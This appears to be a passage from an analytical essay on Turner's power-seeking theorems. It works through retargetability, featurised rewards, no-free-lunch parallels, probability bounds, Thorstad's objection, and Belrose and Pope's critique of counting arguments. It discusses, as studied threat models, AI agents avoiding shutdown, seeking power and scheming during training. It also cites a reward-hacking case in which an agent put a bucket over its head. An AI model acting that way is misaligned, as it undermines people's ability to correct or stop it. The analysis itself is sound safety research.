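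Suppose only three of the six Pac-Man goals are plausible, with utilities for death, the cherry and the apple of (10, 5, 0), (0, 5, 10) and (0, 10, 5). The first goal favours dying. Swapping its utilities for death and the apple gives the second goal, which is plausible, but swapping those for death and the cherry gives (5, 10, 0), which is not. The condition therefore holds for only one swap, which guarantees only that at least as many plausible goals favour living as favour dying. The actual ratio is two to one, so meeting the condition for both swaps is sufficient for that ratio but not necessary. If the only plausible goals were (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), the condition would fail for both swaps, and every plausible goal would favour dying.

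A designer might try to make the condition fail on purpose. Turner imagines an agent that sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and whose utility function is guaranteed to give zero to any history with a green pixel. This guarantee rules out retargeted goals that reward power-seeking. He thinks it is risky to rely on knowing this much about a goal, because much of the difficulty of alignment is that people don't know what the objectives they specify will lead to.

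### Rewards based on features

To represent goals that people might write, Turner lets the reward depend only on a few features of a state. If $\text{feat}(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a list of weights, then the reward is

$$R(s)=\text{feat}(s)^\top\alpha.$$

If we reshuffle the weights on the features instead of the rewards of individual states, every resulting goal is still a simple rule about the same features.

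In Turner's first example, an agent that maximises average reward stands in the middle of a small grid. On the left are a blank square and a triangle, and on the right are a blank square, a circle and a star. The agent can stay on any of these squares. If each square can have its own reward, only one whole copy of the two squares on the left fits into the three on the right, so the theorem guarantees that going right is at least as good for half of every orbit. When all five rewards are different, going right is better for three fifths of the orbit.

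Now suppose that the reward depends only on which shape the agent is standing on. A blank square has no shape, so its reward is zero. Writing the features in the order triangle, circle, star, the agent can obtain

$$\text{left: }\{(1,0,0),(0,0,0)\},\qquad \text{right: }\{(0,1,0),(0,0,0),(0,0,1)\}.$$

Swapping the triangle with either the circle or the star turns the left set into part of the right set. These two copies of the left set raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, going left is best only when the triangle has weight 3, which happens in two of the six orders. The featurised goals favour the right more strongly because they treat the two blank squares as the same outcome, which removes one outcome from each side.

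Turner gives a general condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Let $\phi$ permute the states and let $P$ permute the features. The condition is that describing a state and then swapping its features gives the same result as swapping the states and then describing the new one:

$$P\,\text{feat}(s)=\text{feat}(\phi(s))\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

It follows that

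$$\text{feat}(\phi(s))^\top(P\alpha)=\text{feat}(s)^\top P^\top P\alpha=\text{feat}(s)^\top\alpha,$$

so with the swapped weights, $\phi(s)$ earns exactly what $s$ earned before. In the grid, swapping the two blank squares and swapping the triangle's square with the circle's corresponds to swapping the triangle and circle weights.

In the next example the features are the agent's coordinates, so that $R(x,y)=\alpha_1x+\alpha_2y$. If going up leads only to the square $(0,1)$ and going right can lead to $(1,0)$, swapping the two weights turns every goal that favours going up into one that favours going right. The usual guarantee of one half follows. But suppose that the available squares are instead

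$$\text{left: }\{(-1,0),(-1,-1)\},\qquad \text{right: }\{(1,0),(1,1)\}.$$

Swapping the coordinates on the left gives $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, neither of which is available on the right. The right therefore contains no copy of the left, and the guarantee does not hold, even though the two sides look like mirror images. When both weights are $-1$, the agent can earn 2 on the left and at best $-1$ on the right. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so this goal is the only member of its orbit and the whole orbit favours going left. When both weights are $+1$, the whole orbit favours going right.

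Multiplying both weights by $-1$ turns every goal that favours one side into a goal that favours the other. If the set of plausible goals contains the negative of each of its members, equally many favour each side, but if people only assign positive weights to these coordinates, all plausible goals favour going right. We can't tell which case holds by reshuffling weights, because that never turns a positive weight into a negative one.

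Features can also be too crude to support any tendency. Suppose the only two features are whether the agent is dead and whether it is alive. Each option then offers one feature vector, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and swapping the two weights turns a goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other. The ratio of goals that favour staying alive to goals that favour dying is therefore one to one, even if an agent that stays alive can reach a thousand final states, because these goals cannot value those states differently. For rewards over states, which can, the ratio would be 1,000 to one.

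### The sign of the weights in StarCraft II

Turner applies the same reasoning to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. He imagines training an agent against an opponent with a fixed policy. The agent's reward at the end of each game is a weighted sum of the resources it holds, and the targeting parameter is the list of weights. The "decision rule" is the whole training process, so the argument depends on how reward shapes what an agent learns.

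If every weight is zero, all games earn the same reward, so training changes nothing and the untrained agent quickly loses to any reasonable opponent. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to get rid of its resources and collect no more, after which losing doesn't affect its reward. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive. Turner sees no real tendency to seek power in the first two cases but a clear one in the third.

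Reshuffling the weights doesn't change how many are positive, so these cases never mix within an orbit. In an orbit with a positive weight, Turner expects no member to produce agents that tend simply to die. The weaker closure condition therefore holds automatically, without checking whether particular reshuffled versions are plausible. In an orbit with only negative weights, there is no majority in favour of gathering resources. The conclusion depends on the assumption that designers will reward having some resource, which is reasonable for this game but isn't part of the theorem.

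One reader objected that even an agent with negative weights might seek power. If it started with a large stock of resources, it might first cripple its opponent to prevent interference, or put up buildings that let it spend faster. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but in StarCraft II as people play it, the starting stock is small and the agent can spend it on one or two units. Whether the agent seeks power therefore depends on the rules of the game as well as the sign of the weights.

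His version for Minecraft, a game about mining and building, adds a condition about learning. The reward is a weighted sum of the iron ore and coal in chests near the agent's starting point after two days in the game. With a positive weight, agents tend to stay alive only if training is good enough for them to discover that filling the chests increases the reward. Otherwise they may never find the reward.

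### The parallel with no-free-lunch theorems

Optimisation researchers encountered the closure condition two decades before the power-seeking theorems. Their "no free lunch" theorems concern algorithms that search a finite set $X$ for a point where a function $f$ has a good value. These algorithms check one point at a time, never repeat a point, and learn about $f$ only from the values they have seen. All such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every function from $X$ to a finite set of values $Y$.

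In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found exactly which smaller sets of functions have this property. Igel and Toussaint (2004) explain in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that when every function in a set $F$ is equally likely, all algorithms have the same average performance by every measure if and only if $F$ is closed under permutation. Here too, a permutation changes which point gets which value. A closed set is made up of complete orbits, and each orbit contains all the functions that take each value the same number of times.

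On four points, the four functions that give one point the value 1 and the others 0 form a closed set. An algorithm needs one, two, three or four checks to find the 1, depending on the function, so it averages 2.5 checks whatever order it checks the points in. Adding a fifth function, with the value 1 at both the first and second points, changes these averages. An algorithm that starts with the first point finds a 1 in the new function immediately, and its average falls to 2.2 checks. An algorithm that starts with the third and fourth points needs three checks for the new function, and its average rises to 2.6. The enlarged set is not closed, because it leaves out the functions with 1s at other pairs of points.

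Closed sets are extremely rare. The number of non-empty closed sets of functions is

$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1\quad\text{out of}\quad 2^{|Y|^{|X|}}-1,$$

as Igel and Toussaint (2003) prove in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*. The binomial coefficient is the number of orbits. For functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of three bits, the closed sets make up only about $10^{-74}$ of the total. In the Pac-Man example, giving each of the three endings a utility of 0, 5 or 10, with repeats allowed, produces 27 goals in 10 orbits. Only 1,023 of the roughly 134 million non-empty sets of these goals are closed, which is fewer than eight in a million.

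We can infer little about practice from this share if the sets people care about happen to be among the closed ones. Igel and Toussaint therefore also look at the structure of real problems. In most of them, some points are neighbours and others are not, and neighbouring points tend to have similar values. Suppose a set contains only functions in which the highest value is never next to the lowest. Some permutation will put the two next to each other, so the set is not closed. For the same reason, a set of goals that give all Dreamland states similar values but allow large differences elsewhere is not closed.

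A limit on complexity can have the same effect. Streeter (2003) shows that the no-free-lunch result does not apply to a set of functions if their description length is sufficiently bounded. This is consistent with the finding by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, that the result does not depend on whether the set is compressible. A set closed under reshuffling can consist entirely of simple functions, such as those that give a single point the value 1. The result stops applying when a length limit admits a simple function but excludes the long, patternless versions produced by reshuffling it. The same is true of goals. "Reach this one state" stays about equally simple when the state changes, but "one point per dot" usually stops being simple when reshuffled.

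The parallel is weaker in the theorems' conclusions. In a no-free-lunch problem, the algorithm can check any remaining point next, so no choice gives access to more points than another, and reshuffling makes all algorithms equal on average. The closest equivalent for an agent is a goal over histories that include its actions, since every first move then leaves equally many outcomes open. Power-seeking results require an environment in which one choice closes off outcomes that another leaves available.

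Closure is both necessary and sufficient for no-free-lunch results when the functions are equally likely, but it is only sufficient for power-seeking results, so the rarity of closed sets weakens the power-seeking argument much less. Of the 63 non-empty sets of the six Pac-Man goals in the original table, only the full set is closed. But 24 sets meet the weaker condition for both swaps, and in 38 at least twice as many goals favour living as favour dying. These figures weight all 63 sets equally, which is not how designers choose goals, but they show that most goals in a set can easily favour living even if the set isn't closed.

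The loss of closure does not establish the opposite conclusion either. According to Igel and Toussaint, a set of functions that is not closed offers no "free lunch", only the possibility of a "free appetizer". Some algorithms do better than others by at least one measure, but the theorem does not identify the algorithms or the size of their advantage. Similarly, showing that plausible goals are not closed under permutation removes a guarantee that most of them favour keeping options open. Whether most of them still do depends on which goals they are, as in the StarCraft example, where every set of weights with a positive entry gave the agent a reason to survive.

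## Turning "most goals" into a probability

The theorems count every member of an orbit once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. A forecast of what a real agent will do has to weight each goal by the probability that the agent has it, and counting doesn't give those probabilities. Suppose a designer gives Pac-Man utilities of 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple 90% of the time, and uses each of the other five ways of assigning these utilities 2% of the time. Pac-Man then dies with probability 92%, although four of the six assignments favour survival.

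### Permuted goals, permuted distributions and actual beliefs

The phrase "most goals favour survival" can mean several different things. Suppose someone is sure that Pac-Man's goal rewards exactly one ending, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the rewarded ending is death, a 15% chance that it is the cherry and a 5% chance that it is the apple.

| Claim | In this example | True? |
|---|---|---|
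| Most permutations of a goal favour survival | Two of the three single-ending goals reward a fruit | Yes |
| Most permutations of the distribution make survival likelier than death | Survival has probability 20% in two of the six versions, 85% in two and 95% in two | Yes |
| Survival is likelier than death under the distribution this person actually holds | Survival has probability 20% | No |

Assigning 80%, 15% and 5% to the three endings in every possible order gives the six versions of the distribution. The theorems prove the claims about these permutations, but a forecast concerns the distribution someone actually holds.

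Turner has illustrated the theorems with Minesweeper, a computer game in which the player tries to avoid hidden mines. Suppose that for every square on the board, either that square or its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. Then any method of choosing squares, or the same method with all its choices reflected, hits a mine at least half the time. But a player who knows that one side of the diagonal is clear can still click there safely.

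Turner and colleagues write that their results do not depend on uncertainty about the agent's goal, because they also cover distributions that put all their weight on one known reward function. This is true of the claims about permutations. But if we know the goal, we can predict what an optimal agent will do by working out what is optimal for that goal, and it is irrelevant how many permuted versions of the goal make a different behaviour optimal.

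The theorems do support a forecast for some distributions. When rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, the distribution is the only member of its orbit, so it must be among the half or more for which the larger set does at least as well. The same is true of any distribution that meets Tarsney's condition that every reshuffling of the utilities is equally likely.

The person in the example would have such a distribution if they were completely unsure which figure belongs to which ending. With equal weight on the six versions, each ending has a probability of one-third, and survival has a probability of two-thirds.

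The factor $n$ makes no difference when a distribution's orbit has only one member. Then $|W|\geq n|L|$ can hold only if $L$ is empty, whether $n$ is 1 or 1,000, so we learn only that the larger set is at least as probable as the smaller one. To recover the factor, we have to count individual goals, as in the earlier three-to-one ratio for avoiding shutdown.

### A bound on the odds

Few people's beliefs about an agent's goal are this symmetrical, but a weaker assumption still bounds the odds. The bound is simple to derive and uses the same pairing of goals as the theorems.

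Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent has goal $\theta$, and suppose for simplicity that the possible goals form a list. Let $L$ now contain every goal on the list that favours the smaller set $A$, and $W$ every goal that favours the larger set $B$. As in the theorem about several copies, each goal in $L$ has $n$ retargeted versions in $W$, and no two goals share one. Now assume that each retargeted version is at least $1/k$ times as probable as the goal it came from. Then

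$$p(W)\ \geq\ \sum_{\theta\in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(\phi_i\cdot\theta)\ \geq\ \sum_{\theta\in L}n\cdot\frac{p(\theta)}{k}\ =\ \frac{n}{k}\,p(L).$$

The odds of a goal that favours $B$ against one that favours $A$ are therefore at least $n/k$. Since $p(W)$ and $p(L)$ add up to at most 1, this also gives $p(L)\leq k/(n+k)$.

| $n$ | $k$ | Odds for the larger set are at least | Goals that favour the smaller set have probability at most |
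|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 30 | 1 to 10 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 33,333 to 1 | 0.003% |

The shutdown state has three copies in the two-room environment. With $k=1$, retargeted goals are at least as probable as the originals, and the bound reproduces the three-quarters guarantee as a probability. With $k=30$, a goal that favours shutdown can be 30 times as probable as each of its retargeted versions, and the bound is too weak to be useful. With a million copies, however, the same 30-fold preference makes little difference to the bound.

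If the agent maximises and never faces a tie, these are also the odds that it picks from $B$. For an agent that chooses partly at random, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, they are only the odds that its goal makes $B$ the more likely choice.

The assumption about $k$ is much weaker than giving all goals equal probability, because it compares each goal in $L$ only with its own retargeted versions. However, no finite $k$ works if one of those versions has probability zero, as happens when the closure condition on plausible goals fails.

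We can relax this too. If the $i$-th retargeted version is at least $1/k_i$ times as probable as the original, the same argument gives odds of at least

$$\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{k_n},$$

where an impossible version simply contributes nothing. Suppose only 100 of a million versions are at all plausible, and each of those is one-thirtieth as probable as the original. The odds for the larger set are still at least 3.3 to 1.

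### Why more copies may not help

In the last row of the table, $k$ stays at 30 while $n$ rises to a million. That may be unrealistic, because people tend to choose goals they can describe briefly, and reshuffling a simple goal usually produces a complicated one.

To see what this does to the bound, suppose that every extra bit in a goal's shortest description halves its probability. One way to describe a retargeted goal is to give the original goal and then say which swap to apply. Picking out one of a million swaps takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is about a million, and the instructions for applying it take some further number of bits, $c$. On this reckoning each retargeted goal could be about $n\cdot2^c$ times less probable than the original. With $k=n\cdot2^c$, the bound becomes

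$$\frac{n}{k}=\frac{n}{n\cdot2^c}=2^{-c},$$

and the number of copies has cancelled out. If $c$ is 5, the guaranteed odds are 1 to 32, whether there are ten copies or a million.

Giving some swaps shorter names does not avoid this. By Kraft's inequality, if the $i$-th swap has a name of $\ell_i$ bits, and no name is the beginning of another, then the sum of $2^{-\ell_i}$ over all swaps is at most 1. Adding up the contributions of all swaps therefore still guarantees odds of at most $2^{-c}$.

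Turner once used this reasoning, with a single swap, to argue that a distribution favouring simple goals must give some probability to goals that favour keeping options open. His original version mistakenly treated $c$ as the same for every environment, when a program that searches for a suitable swap has to include a description of the environment. If that description takes 100 bits, the guaranteed odds fall to about 1 in $10^{30}$. Turner expected the true odds to be far higher, since many retargeted goals can be described without first describing the original goal.

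Suppose each goal rewards a single ending, and there are a million endings besides shutdown. If every ending, including shutdown, has a label of the same length, these goals are all equally complicated, so $k=1$ and the odds are a million to one. But if the label for shutdown is 20 bits shorter than the others, $k$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, and the odds drop to about 0.95 to 1. We can make these odds as large or as small as we like by changing the language in which we describe goals. An appeal to simplicity therefore settles little until someone shows which language matches the way real agents get their goals.

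An agent can be very likely to stay on even when the bound is low, so a low bound is not evidence of safety. Suppose goals that favour shutdown have a total probability of 1%, their three retargeted versions are each one-thirtieth as probable, for a total of 0.1%, and the remaining 98.9% is on unrelated goals that all favour staying on. The bound guarantees odds of only 1 to 10 in favour of staying on, but the actual odds are 99 to 1. A large $k$ shows only that the agent is unlikely to have a retargeted version of a goal that favours shutdown. It may still have some other goal that favours staying on. In StarCraft II, for example, almost any goal would favour staying on if designers rewarded the agent for holding resources.

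### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad illustrates his objection to counting reshuffled goals with an agent in the two-room environment. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2, two states in the right room at 1, and the start and the two entrances at 0, so it does best to shut itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with one of the 1s, the agent prefers the right room, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, it prefers the left.

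An average-optimal agent avoids shutdown under 1,210 of the 1,680 distinct arrangements of these eight values. It shuts down under 321, and under the other 149 both choices are optimal. Thorstad calls the permuted versions motivationally inert and argues that none of this affects the agent he described, which acts on the values it has.

He then considers a more charitable reading, in which the concern is agents that designers could easily have built instead. If a slightly different design or training environment would have given the agent a reshuffled version of its values, then an agent that accepts shutdown does so only by luck, and among many such agents we should expect a good number to resist.

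Thorstad answers with his example of the old lady. He argues that someone who prefers helping her to robbing her could not easily have had those two values swapped, even with different parents, genes and upbringing. With blackmail and murder added to the options, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the values favour a crime, but people with those values would be extremely rare. In the bound, the extra crimes increase $n$ by only a few, when $k$ is already enormous.

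A simple model supports him on the number of options. Suppose designers try to give an agent a goal that ranks shutdown highest among 100 endings. They succeed 99% of the time, and otherwise the agent gets a goal with the same endings ranked in random order. It then avoids shutdown with probability $0.01\times0.99$, or 0.99%. With a million endings, the figure is about 1%. Extra endings hardly affect the overall risk, although an agent whose goal goes wrong will almost certainly avoid shutdown. The theorems do not provide the 1% chance of failure, so it has to come from another source.

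Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that without further information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. They acknowledge that we do have further information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage bad power-seeking. The word "bad" is needed because people sometimes want an agent to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's example is a robotic map-maker that should protect itself from being deactivated.

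The reply amounts to claiming that designers fail fairly often. The theorems don't model a person trying to write down a goal, so the evidence has to come from experience. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. He accepts that designers make such mistakes, but argues that the mistakes are much less likely with systems that understand what people mean. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

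The tomato case also suggests that real mistakes are near misses rather than random reshufflings. The faulty reward matched the intended one as long as the agent could see the tomatoes. If most real failures are like this, it is wrong to assume that a failed goal is a random member of the orbit, and we can no longer be nearly certain that an agent with a failed goal will avoid shutdown. A near miss can be more or less dangerous than a random reshuffling, and we can't tell which by counting goals.

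Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent with an imperfect capacity for moral learning would still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His argument also assumes that the agent would come to value the outcome it learns people consider better, which it might not. In the GPT-4o exchange, the model recognised an unacceptable plan and rejected it in conversation, which is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do when it could carry out such a plan.

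### The principle of indifference

The simplest way to turn a count into a probability is to give every reshuffled goal the same weight. This applies the principle of indifference, under which we should treat possibilities as equally probable unless we have a reason to favour some. In the general pattern that *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes, we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

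Philosophers have long known that this principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. Those are the cubes with a volume below one-eighth of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely instead, they make up only an eighth of the output.

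The agent that flips one of four pixels at each step also shows that treating reshuffled goals as equally likely gives a probability only after someone has chosen the list of outcomes. Suppose the agent has three steps, all the outcomes have different utilities, and every reshuffling of those utilities is equally likely. Then keeping control is optimal with probability 7/8 if the outcomes are final states, 16/17 if they are sequences of images, and 1/2 if they are whole histories that include the agent's actions.

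In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argue against arguments of this type. They focus on an argument, discussed by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well during training in order to pursue hidden aims later. The reasoning is that very many goals could lead a system to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to perform well without scheming.

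Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. They take a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about $2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions give the right answer on all 992 examples. Of these, the functions that get most of the remaining sums wrong outnumber the others by a factor with about 185 million digits. By the counting argument, the network should have failed on sums it hadn't seen, but networks trained on this problem do generalise.

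Networks can fail in this way. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training rarely produces such networks, although many of them lie close to the ones it does find. In the addition example, the bound's $n$ is astronomically large, so $k$ must be larger still. The example shows that a bias towards some possibilities can outweigh even a very large majority of possibilities on the other side.

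Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They argue that it seems to work for dice only because people make dice that land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect most dice to end up tilted on an edge or a corner. The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but apply it only to the most fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. Belrose and Pope reject this restriction, and add that the argument about scheming would fail even with it, because goals aren't fundamental. On their view, an AI system learns many habits that depend on the context, and its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

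If a system stored its goal in a separate slot, as Carlsmith says some discussions of scheming assume, someone could permute the goal and leave everything else alone. If its goal is only a summary of many habits, permuting the goal means replacing those habits, and some replacements may be far harder to produce than others. Even with a separate slot, some goals could be more likely than others to end up in it.

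The power-seeking theorems are statements about counts, so they do not assume indifference. Converting the counts into probabilities requires an assumption about one's beliefs, but a weaker one than full indifference. For shutdown, it is enough that those beliefs treat the shutdown state and $r_1$ alike. Even this is doubtful, because shutdown is the state that designers have most reason to treat differently.

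### Counting settings instead of goals

Some critics replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted only a crude form of counting. In the online discussion of their essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others defended a version that counts a network's parameter settings instead of the functions those settings produce.

Suppose ten bits control a toy machine's behaviour, giving 1,024 possible settings. A simple rule that depends on only three of the bits leaves the other seven free, so 128 settings implement it. A rule that depends on all ten has just one setting. If every setting is equally likely, the simpler rule is 128 times as probable. Simple rules that generalise can therefore have most of the probability even though they are a tiny minority of all rules.

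One commenter concluded from this that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A list of all possible goals is much longer than a list that contains only helpfulness. Equivalently, it takes fewer bits to specify that a system has some goal, and let random bits in memory determine which one, than to specify that its goal is helpfulness. The commenter argued that neither version predicts that networks will fail to generalise.

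If this reply is right, the retargeting argument also needs a count of settings. The value of $k$ would then be the number of settings that produce the original goal, divided by the number that produce its retargeted version. A permutation pairs goals one to one, but this gives no reason to think that similar numbers of settings produce the two goals in a pair. To have such a reason, we would need relabelling the outcomes to turn each setting that produces the original goal into a different setting that produces the retargeted one. This could hold for a network that treats the outcomes alike, but not if the code or the training data single one of them out.

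Another participant asked what counting adds once every possibility has a weight. Counting works for lottery tickets because each has the same chance of winning. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost all the possible guesses about it are wrong. A defender of counting answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability, and that under every reasonable weighting most goals still differ from what people want. For permuted goals, this is the claim that $n$ is larger than $k$, but the discussion contains no estimate of either.

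A stronger reply is that training might not make retargeted goals improbable, because agents with such goals might not show the bad behaviour that training would correct. An agent that understood its situation could have almost any goal and still behave well until training was over. Good behaviour would then not distinguish the original goal from its retargeted versions, and would give no reason to think that $k$ is large. The commenter who made this point conceded that if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

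Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training would avoid them all. He admits that this argument is not especially principled. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted that neural networks fail to generalise. Another reader objected that researchers had spent years developing techniques to prevent that failure, so its rarity today doesn't show that it was always unlikely.

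Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference is not enough to justify such a low figure, because without equal weights the probability is unknown. They also need their claims about which systems training tends to produce.

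## Applying the argument to trained agents

Most of the decision rules so far apply a utility function directly, but developers do not put one into a neural network. They choose a reward function, train the network with it, and get a policy that may or may not pursue what they rewarded. The whole training process is then the decision rule, as in the StarCraft II example. Turner proposed this approach in 2021, and Turner and Tadepalli developed it in their 2022 paper. In that paper, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces.

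Training involves chance, because the network starts with random weights and the agent explores at random. A reward function $R$ therefore leads to a probability distribution over policies. Let

$$f(X\mid R)=\Pr_{\pi\sim\text{train}(R)}\big(\pi\text{ brings about an outcome in }X\big),$$

so that $f(X\mid R)$ is the chance that a newly trained agent ends up in $X$. The counting theorems then apply to $f$ as they would to any other decision rule.

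### The training retargetability criterion

Suppose that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ through the involutions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$. Turner's criterion applies the earlier test for decision rules to training, and requires that

$$f(A\mid R)\ \leq\ f(\phi_i\cdot A\mid\phi_i\cdot R)$$

for every $i$ and every $R$ in a set of reward functions that is closed under permutation. For example, if rewarding a simulated robot for moving along one axis trains it to move that way, rewarding the other axis should work at least as well. Turner concludes that $f(B\mid R)\geq^n_{\text{most}}f(A\mid R)$.

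With several copies, the earlier test also required each swap to leave the probabilities of the other copies unchanged, which would be very hard to check for a real training process. That requirement is unnecessary if $A$ and $B$ do not overlap and every trained agent ends up in one or the other. The test then only requires that whenever training with $R$ produces $A$ more than half the time, training with $\phi_i\cdot R$ produces $\phi_i\cdot A$ more than half the time. Two swaps cannot lead to the same reward function, because training with it would then have to produce two separate copies of $A$, each more than half the time.

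The criterion can fail when outcomes that need power are harder to learn. Turner imagines an agent with a trillion actions, two of which lead right, with the rest split evenly between up and down. A short training run will almost never try an action that leads right, so rewarding the state on the right has no effect. Given unlimited time, a standard learning algorithm would try every action and the symmetry would return.

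### A learner with five actions

Turner and Tadepalli work through a small case in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the five opening moves of Montezuma's Revenge, each with a fixed reward. This is a bandit problem. The agent keeps an estimate of each move's reward and usually takes the move with the highest estimate, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it tries one of the other four at random. After each trial it replaces that move's estimate with the reward it received. After 100 trials it settles on the move with the highest estimate.

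The agent only has to try the best move once to learn that it is best. The chance that it does so in $T$ trials is at least

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{T},$$

which is 92% for $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If going down has the highest reward, swapping that reward with another move's will usually make the agent settle on the other move. There are four such swaps, so training favours the other moves over going down by at least four to one.

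Turner and Tadepalli's proof allows any starting estimates and treats the chance of finding the best move as close to 1. That assumption fails if the agent explores too little. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guaranteed chance is only 22%. Suppose the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for going down and −1 for every other move. It almost always goes down first and keeps doing so until it happens to try something better. After 100 trials, it is more likely than not to settle on going down if that move's reward is 3, 4 or 5. So 72 of the 120 reshufflings favour going down, which reverses the majority. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, only the 24 reshufflings that give going down the highest reward favour it.

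If all the starting estimates are equal and the agent breaks ties at random, its training treats the five moves alike, and the four-to-one result holds for any $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the agent must explore enough to overcome its initial bias.

### Leaving the first room

In the full game, the player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets, but the first room contains only a key. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the agent's reward at the end of each episode is a weighted sum of the items it is holding. They treat the weights as the targeting parameter and ask whether most ways of reshuffling them train the agent to leave the first room.

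DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2015, cannot be retargeted to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge by changing how much reward each item gives. It scored zero in the game, so it never picked up even the first key. It would therefore receive only zeros whatever the items were worth, and would learn the same behaviour.

Now suppose an algorithm can also explore three rooms to the right. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. According to Turner and Tadepalli, an agent that leaves can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume the weights are positive and all different, and argue that an agent that stays must value the key above the sword. Swapping the weights of the key and the sword would then make the agent leave to get the sword.

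The swap argument works if the agent has to choose between a key and a sword. But if it can have both, as the paper's list implies, having both is better than having only the key whenever both weights are positive. An agent that has learned how to get both will then leave without any retargeting, so the conclusion holds but does not depend on the swap.

For the whole level, Turner and Tadepalli prove results about an agent that can reach any final screen the game allows and picks one with the highest reward. Swapping the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet gives a majority of at least three to one for leaving. If each screen can have its own reward, the guaranteed ratio is the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Neither proof involves learning, but they expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that is much better at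 exploring the game, to be highly retargetable because it can discover many combinations of items and remember how to reach them.

### Do better algorithms become more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that training methods are often impressive because designers can redirect them. If the only reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for being at the starting position, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the reward moves to the end of the game, a weak algorithm learns nothing useful, while a strong one learns to win. They argued in 2022 that agents of the time failed to resist shutdown because they could not learn such complex behaviour, not because their rewards favoured accepting it.

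The steps in this argument have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A five-action learner avoids any given action under most rewards | Proved, if it explores enough |
| An agent that can reach any final screen tends to leave the first room | Proved |
| No item weights can retarget DQN out of the first room | Inferred from its score of zero |
| Go-Explore is highly retargetable | Informal argument |
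| More capable training is generally more retargetable | Speculation |
| Different rewards give capable agents different internal goals | Speculation |
| Advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world | Depends on both speculative claims |

Retargetability also gives designers more control. One critic describes a game that an agent can end at any of a million steps, where each possible reward function favours ending it at a different step. For half of these functions, the agent does best by playing past the midpoint. But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can reward stopping there, and a good training method will produce an agent that does so. If training always gave agents the goals that designers rewarded, counting the other possible reward functions would have little bearing on the result.

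### Reward as a training signal

Turner came to think that his earlier work had misunderstood what reward does. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the network's weights $w$ determine the probability $\pi_w(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the simplest version, the update after an action is

$$\Delta w\ \propto\ G\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s),$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed. A high $G$ makes the action more likely in that state, and usually in similar ones. Reward therefore controls how training changes the network, but the network does not need to represent reward or aim for it. Turner would rather call the reward function a "reinforcement function".

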